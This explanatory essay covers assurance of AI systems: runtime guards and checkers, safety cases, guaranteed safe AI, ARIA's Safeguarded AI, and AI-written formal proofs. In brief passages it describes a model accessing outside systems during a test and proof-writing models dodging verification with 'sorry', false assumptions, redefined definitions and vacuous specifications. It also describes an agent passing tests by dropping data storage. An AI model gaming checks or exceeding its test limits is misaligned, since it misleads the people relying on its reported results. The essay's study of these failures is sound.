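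## Can a system be assured without proving its AI correct?

Nobody has yet turned a leading AI model into a readable program, and verifiers cannot handle networks of that size. An engineer who needs a guarantee can instead get it from a component simpler than the AI, such as a program that checks the AI's output. Rushby suggested this in 1988 when he proposed checking each aircraft-loading plan instead of proving the planner correct. If a loading plan fails the check, staff can run the planner again. A moving vehicle cannot wait for a better plan, so it also needs a safe fallback action that the checker can substitute at any moment.

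### A cart that stops at the line

Suppose a driverless cart runs along a straight track and must never cross a stop line. Once a second, an unverified AI planner proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second, hold the current speed or slow down. The fallback is to brake, which reduces the speed by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop, or 16 metres from a speed of 8.

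The checker accepts a proposal only if the cart could still stop in time after following it for one second. Otherwise it brakes. The planner in this table is a bad one that never proposes slowing down:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance to line (m) | Proposal | Distance it would leave (m) | Distance then needed to stop (m) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | Speed up | 21 | 25 | Brakes |
| 6 | 23 | Speed up | 16 | 16 | Accepts |
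| 8 | 16 | Hold | 8 | 16 | Brakes |
| 6 | 9 | Hold | 3 | 9 | Brakes |
| 4 | 4 | Hold | 0 | 4 | Brakes |
| 2 | 1 | Hold | −1 | 1 | Brakes |

The cart ends up stationary, exactly at the line. To prove that it never crosses, take as the invariant that the distance to the line, d, is at least v²/4. If the checker accepts a proposal, it has just confirmed that the invariant will still hold. If it brakes, the cart travels v − 1 metres in the next second and slows to v − 2, so the spare distance is

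(d − v + 1) − (v − 2)²/4 = d − v²/4

which is the same as before. (Below 2 metres per second, the cart stops within the second, after v²/4 metres.) The proof does not mention how the planner works, so its developers can retrain it every week without anyone having to redo the proof.

The guarantee does depend on several other things:

- The sensors must never overstate the distance or understate the speed. If the distance reading is 1 metre too high, the cart can stop 1 metre past the line.
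- The brakes must work as well as the proof assumes. If a wet track halves their effect, the cart needs 32 metres to stop from a speed of 8.
- The checker must finish on time, and the planner must have no way to bypass it or alter its memory.
- The line must be in the right place, and stopping must be safe. An aircraft has no brake that holds it still in the air.

Engineers can allow for some errors, for example by subtracting 2 metres from every distance reading, but the cart will then brake earlier than it needs to. They have to support each assumption with tests, physics or a separate proof.

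### Why testing an AI component is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby make a detailed case for this strategy in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), where they call the checking component a guard. By assurance they mean giving good reasons to believe that a system will cause harm only very rarely. They take their standard for "very rarely" from aviation, where regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the working life of all aircraft of a given type, which allows about one such failure per billion flight hours.

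Testing cannot establish such a figure. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Supporting a claim about a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of tests, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

Aircraft nevertheless meet the standard because engineers also understand how they work. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, after studying a design, that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical argument that n hours of testing without a failure then make another 10n hours without one likely. The engineers don't need to establish everything before the first flight. If the new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin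 with, and that year's experience supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the earliest passengers run a higher risk, although it should still be tolerable.

The classical standard for critical parts is therefore "near-complete understanding". Engineers must know what each part does, how and why it does it, and in what surroundings. They first identify the hazards and write requirements that deal with them. Then they must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything in the program that nobody asked for is harmless. A software library often fails the last condition at first, because somebody who needs one function has to install hundreds of others.

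Bloomfield and Rushby think AI components cannot meet this standard. A trained network usually has no specification to check it against, and its developers have no strong way to guarantee that it will behave as well on new inputs as on its training examples. A large model can also do many things that nobody asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby compare current proofs about neural networks to static analysis, which checks a program for particular kinds of mistake, and do not think these proofs solve the problem. The comparison seems fair for the ACAS Xu proofs, which covered only the networks' advice.

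### Where the guard cannot see

A system is easiest to guard when its safety rule can be checked without AI. For example, an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it is about to leave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a system fully assurable, and an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses the approach. Designers can sometimes make a project this simple, for example by giving a driverless bus its own fenced track so that it does not have to recognise pedestrians.

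A guard can use physics to calculate whether the car will hit somebody at a given position, but on an ordinary street it usually has to get that position from the same neural networks as the planner. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her, among vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard that relied on the same information would have had no correct path to check for a collision.

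One approach is to add a guard with cruder sensors that engineers can understand, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking when something is close ahead. But forward collisions are only part of the problem. A US study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard would also brake hard for harmless objects.

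Another remedy is a second AI with its own sensors and training data. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 situations, and they fail independently, both will miss one in the same situation once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any system. If both miss the pedestrian in one such situation per 100,000 overall, they will fail together at least 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that such failures are independent.

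Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining these remedies in the way a nuclear power station does. The station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift, and a simple, highly assured shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. In a car, the main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and continue over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstacle and stop the car violently. A second, more cautious AI could change lanes before that happened. Nobody has to prove much about the second AI, because it serves only to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using different emergency guards for different conditions, such as dense traffic and motorways, with an assured detector to choose between them.

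This is a sensible design, but the guarantee covers only dangers that the emergency guards can detect. Nobody has shown that such guards can detect enough of the dangers on a city street.

### Rushby in 1988 and now

Much of this continues Rushby's 1988 argument, including his separate limit on the worst acceptable behaviour and his view that the most critical software should behave least like AI.

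He also doubted then that people would reliably catch a program's mistakes. In the new report, Bloomfield and Rushby add that people can misread situations too. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, smoke in the cabin led the pilots to shut down the wrong engine, although several instruments showed which one had failed. They conclude that an AI assistant would need to work out what the pilots wrongly believed, as well as what was wrong with the aircraft.

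Rushby has mainly changed what he expects from proof. In 1988 he looked for provable properties of the AI program itself, as with the grocery rules. With neural networks, he relies on proofs and other evidence about the conventional parts around them. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should move the other way.

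### General-purpose models

To build a guard, developers need to know what it should prevent, and for a general-purpose language model this depends on what people use it for. A model used only for medical advice does not need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such answers. But the company that sells the underlying model cannot foresee every use. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies to build safeguards into the model itself. They think these may help but can offer no assurance, because a misunderstanding in the model can affect both its answer and its safeguards.

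The approach works better when the model produces something that a conventional tool can check, such as a plan or a computer program. If the check fails, the model can use the error report to try again. However, the tool may not work on a very original design. For example, a simulator written for symmetrical aircraft may give wrong results for an asymmetrical one.

Fixing failures as they appear may not help much either. A system that fails once in a million uses might have 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses, or 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, the developers will have seen almost all the faults in the first case. In the second, they will have seen about 1,000, and repairing them all would still leave the system failing 99 per cent as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the serious failures of language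 models come from many rare faults, as in the second case.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend the guarantee to systems that act in complicated surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

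In the cart example, the equations for speed and braking are the world model, the rule about the line is the specification, and the algebra is the proof. Like the cart's checker, the scheme doesn't have to depend on how the AI works, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a backup controller has to bring the system to a safe state, because simply switching a system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car at speed.

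The world model often has to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier can check every possibility. For example, the model might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. After three seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they started, and the car would have to avoid that whole circle. The model stays simple enough to read, but a car that had to avoid every pedestrian's circle might hardly move on a crowded street.

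In 2022, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry set out principles for verified AI. One is to write a specification for the whole system when nobody can write one for a component. "Recognise pedestrians correctly" has no exact definition in terms of pixels, but "do not hit anybody" has a fairly clear one in terms of positions. Engineers can then work backwards from the system's specification to what each component must do. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so its cameras and networks have to detect a pedestrian in its path at least 15 metres away.

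This improves on trying to define a pedestrian because engineers then know what to test, but it does not show that the network passes. Seshia and his colleagues also recommend replacing networks with simplified descriptions that are easier to analyse, and checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees. Some of the difficulty would remain even if we knew every law of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws, so people have to collect data. They give three replies to the general objection.

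A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. This guarantee can weaken quickly. With one step per second and ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 per cent in under 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99 per cent for a whole day would require ε to be below about one in 8.6 million. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and for a complicated environment that brings back the problem of testing for very rare failures.

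They also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But an AI might succeed by correcting its mistakes as it went along, and it would need only one plan to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. The AI's model might also be as unreadable as the rest of it.

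The remaining reply, and the strongest of the three, is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This justifies writing the assumptions down, but some strategies need far fewer of them than others. An engineer can check the assumptions behind a block of airspace one by one, which nobody could do for a model of an economy.

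Writing the specification is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may match people's judgements in ordinary situations but not once an AI is trying hard to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches also require someone to specify what an AI should aim for, and that AI could help by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict.

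Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They think the basic problem is getting an accurate model of the surroundings, whether a planner or a guard uses it. They disagree less with Dalrymple and colleagues about simple targets. Even if the larger programme fails, Dalrymple's group would welcome DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

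### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as running an electricity grid. The programme's backers hoped success would build support for a rule requiring powerful AI to operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

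In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. He said ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he thought he would probably not choose any of the teams. The £18 million for the cancelled part went instead to software tools for modelling and proof.

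ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects in physical systems, though the teams it had already funded could finish their work. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

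In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page describes another call, which offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security products that a separate team will then attack.

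A proof about software needs a much simpler world model than a proof about a power grid, because people designed both the programming language and the processor. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. One of them was seL4, the core of an operating system, which can keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. The cart's checker needs that kind of protection from its planner.

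ARIA gave the speed of AI progress and the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks as its reasons for changing course. The change did not result from a finding that the physical world was impossible to model. Still, it leaves the original proposal largely untested in the physical systems it was designed for, though Ammann's plan keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

### From certificates to safety cases

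Certifiers have to judge the whole argument for a system, of which a proof is usually a small part. The standard way to set it out is an assurance case, which breaks a main claim down into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, or *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) to give its date, states the main claim in general terms: within its defined scope, the system will do what people intend without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. For the cart, a short case might be:

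```
Claim: the cart never crosses the line
    The checker always leaves room to stop       Evidence: the proof
    The brakes are as strong as it assumes       Evidence: tests on wet and dry track
    The sensors never overstate the distance     Evidence: calibration and inspection
    The planner cannot bypass the checker        Evidence: analysis of the wiring and software
```

Bloomfield and Rushby require the smaller claims in such cases to logically imply the larger one, and they want people to search hard for anything that would overturn it. Evidence must also support a useful claim, such as the absence of a certain kind of fault, and not merely show that a team carried out a certain security test. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that a logically complete case is impossible for a car on open roads. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the case can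 list what remains unknown, so that engineers can monitor those points or openly accept the risk. For example, if a car should keep 1 metre away from pedestrians, engineers can count how often it comes closer rather than wait for a collision.

Aviation adds supervision after approval. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents, investigators examine them, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Certifiers have been more cautious about machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers programs that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent ones for later. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation.

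AI companies have started to adopt safety cases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes safety cases based on evidence and argument. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

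These cases have the same general form as the cart's, but their subject is much harder. A cart has one track and one line, whereas users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that the effort put into assurance must match the danger. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance usually costs more than development, yet they found AI companies relying on small teams of testers to rule out far greater catastrophes. They want those companies to make it possible to attach outside checks to their models, so that product developers can add guards against the hazards of each product.

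## Does it matter that AI can now write the proofs?

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on are conventional programs, so engineers can try to prove them correct. For decades this took too much work for almost everyone. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, a length he said people in verification would call large and people planning missile defence would call small. Language models now write proofs that run to millions of lines, which reduces the work, but his other objection, that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for missile defence, still stands.

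### What a proof used to cost

People had passed Parnas's 500 lines long before language models could help. The operating-system core seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, proved 7,500 of the C lines correct. Its members wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand, about 27 for each verified line, and a machine checked them. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and a lot of new research. The journal paper *seL4* assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the system are correct.

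Later proofs removed some of these assumptions. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, the developers recheck them whenever the code changes, and nobody has found a violation of a proved property since 2009.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as the source code requires. A page on the seL4 project's website quotes researchers who tested compilers with random programs. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrongly compiled code, despite using about six years of processor time on it.

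Both projects show that a proof can make a practical difference to a real program. But few organisations would put 25 person-years into verifying fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### How a model and a checker work together

Three common languages in this work are Dafny, Lean and Verus, which checks programs written in Rust. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds annotations such as invariants, and an automatic solver tries to prove the conditions that follow from them, much as Floyd proposed. In Lean, the programmer supplies the steps of the proof or commands for finding them, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

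A language model can take the programmer's place in either arrangement. Suppose somebody asks it for Hoare's division program, with the specification that x = r + y × q and r < y at the end:

1. The model writes the loop and gives "r is never negative" as the invariant.
2. The checker reports that it cannot prove x = r + y × q.
3. The model reads the error message and adds that equation to the invariant.
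4. The checker accepts the program.

People don't have to trust an AI model to use its proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten only wastes computing time. People still have to trust the checker, the specification and whatever the proof assumes about the compiler and the machine.

They also have to check that the model has not avoided the proof. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and Dafny lets a programmer assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, therefore scan each answer for such tricks before they run the checker. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives an example of a trick that is harder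 to spot, which is to redefine "greatest element of a set" to mean any element. The number 2 would then count as the greatest element of the set 2, 5, 9, and a theorem about greatest elements could look the same but be much easier to prove.

Checkers can contain mistakes too. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, mentions that Lean itself had a soundness bug. One precaution is to check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel, as Lwin did for many of his results. But repeating a check can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 processor cores.

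### From single functions to whole libraries

"Vericoding" is Bursuc and colleagues' word for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming puzzles, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The team gave nine language models five attempts at most tasks:

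| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The figure for Verus is probably lower because its proofs have to deal with machine arithmetic, in which numbers can overflow. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had learned mostly from mathematics rather than from proofs about programs.

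These figures are from September 2025 and are now well out of date. In October 2026, Lwin tested coding agents on 100 theorems from existing verified software written in Lean. Claude Opus 5 proved all 100 for a total of $135. GPT-5.6 Sol, using Lwin's tools, also proved all 100, for $62. Some of these proofs rely on unfinished lemmas or extra axioms in the original software, and excluding those proofs lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's total to 88. Lwin's tasks differ from the vericoding ones because the programs already existed and the agents only had to write proofs.

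Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and prove all the code for each of 43 software repositories. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. It usually got stuck on properties that depended on many functions at once, which required it to find a shared invariant. Newer models can manage larger proofs. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra, with some human guidance, to complete a connected Lean development of 28,600 lines.

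The largest projects verify software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted each test into a specification. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail. The attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory overflow that certain inputs could trigger in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

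The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. But they establish much less about each program than seL4's proof, which covers what the kernel should do. A library can satisfy a rule against crashing and still return the wrong answer.

Google DeepMind attempted a fuller specification for the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove security properties of Signal's machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read older messages. The proof covers a small test program, built from Signal's code, for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

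The old objection from cost has therefore lost most of its force, at least for software whose required properties somebody can write down.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Writing down those properties is easy to get wrong. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts numbers and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will rightly accept the proof. The table shows what happens as the specification becomes stricter, using the input 3, 1, 1:

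| Specification | A program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It is also as long as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains every value in the input and no others | Sort, drop repeats, then fill up with the largest value | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each value also appears as often as in the input | Sort the list | 1, 1, 3 |

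Only the last version rules out every wrong answer. A language model that looks for the easiest proof may well find one of the other programs first.

Several teams have measured how often specifications are inadequate. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a much larger problem when they reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. When the system used Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of its answers to a standard set of programming problems, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked such things as whether those programs would finish, but not whether they solved the problem. Only 1.9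 per cent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. A few others had postconditions of their own, which may have been good.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even so, 11 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15 per cent on another. The most likely cause is a specification that missed part of the requirement, though the tests do not show the cause of each failure.

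One remedy is to test the specification on wrong answers. If it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of 3, 1, 1, it is too weak. A specification can also be impossible to meet, as when it requires the output to keep every item in that list and contain no repeats. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and these proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

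Specifications often leave out speed as well. Parnas wrote in 1985 that when a specification does not describe an algorithm, an automatically generated program is usually "woefully inefficient". *AxDafny* (2026) partly supports this. Its agent wrote verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems, but when the researchers translated them into Python and ran the contest's tests, only six passed. Forty-four were too slow and two used too much memory. The translation may have caused some of the slowness.

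A good specification can still be short. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also meet this requirement, but anyone can see whether a file has become smaller. The proof shows that no file ever comes back damaged, which users could not check for themselves.

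### The software that runs AI models

Most of these proofs concern ordinary software that an AI verifies, but researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI companies' own programs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal descriptions of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs, some of which depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but note that such a proof covers only the formal description, which may differ from the code. The same limit applied to NASA's simplified model of the Remote Agent.

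The numerical routines that run a neural network look like better candidates for proof, because they have an exact mathematical purpose. A routine for multiplying matrices must calculate each entry of the result as a sum of products. But computers round their results, so the specification must state how large an error is acceptable. For the program that serves a model to the public, one could specify that one user's text never reaches another user.

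Such proofs would show that the computer runs the network its developers trained and keeps each user's data separate, but not that the network gives true or harmless answers. They could also help show that an AI cannot interfere with its guard.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Parnas distrusted large proofs that only their author had read, and a proof of 180 million lines may have no human reader. Machine checking largely addresses his worry about mistakes in the proof, but it does not explain the program.

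AI may even remove a source of understanding. Rushby learned a great deal from the back-and-forth with the prover, which an agent now handles. Engineers still learn something when an attempted proof fails and exposes a bug.

Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop the program and the proof together, so that the need for a proof would lead to a simpler program. The agents in Ye and colleagues' tests seldom worked that way. They typically settled on a program in the first half of the allotted time and then kept adding to the proof, even when they were stuck. But in five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. It then proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithms. The simpler programs were slower, but the result is some evidence for Dijkstra's idea.

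The proofs have some structure. In 80 of the 82 completed runs, the agent wrote at least one lemma that it used for several specifications. But a lemma that helps an agent finish a proof may not help a person see why the program works.

AI-written proofs also weaken one reason for wanting a program to be understandable. Weizenbaum feared that nobody would dare to change a program that nobody understood. If an agent can rewrite a program and prove it again overnight, an engineer can change it without understanding every line. But the new proof covers only the properties in the specification. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. A proof would not have prevented this either unless the specification required the database to store the data.

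People therefore need to understand the specification even if they never read the program or the proof. For Signal, the specifications and the description of the processor are about 26,000 lines long. Printed in the same format as the seL4 proof, they would fill around 450 pages, while the Signal proof would fill more than 110,000. A team of experts could read 450 pages, but few Signal users will.

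Some mathematical statements are already too long for most people to check. Xena discusses a new machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that a system built by the company Axiom had proved the theorem from them. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believed, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. It is much less reassuring for a new program, since a proof also succeeds when the specification is too weak.
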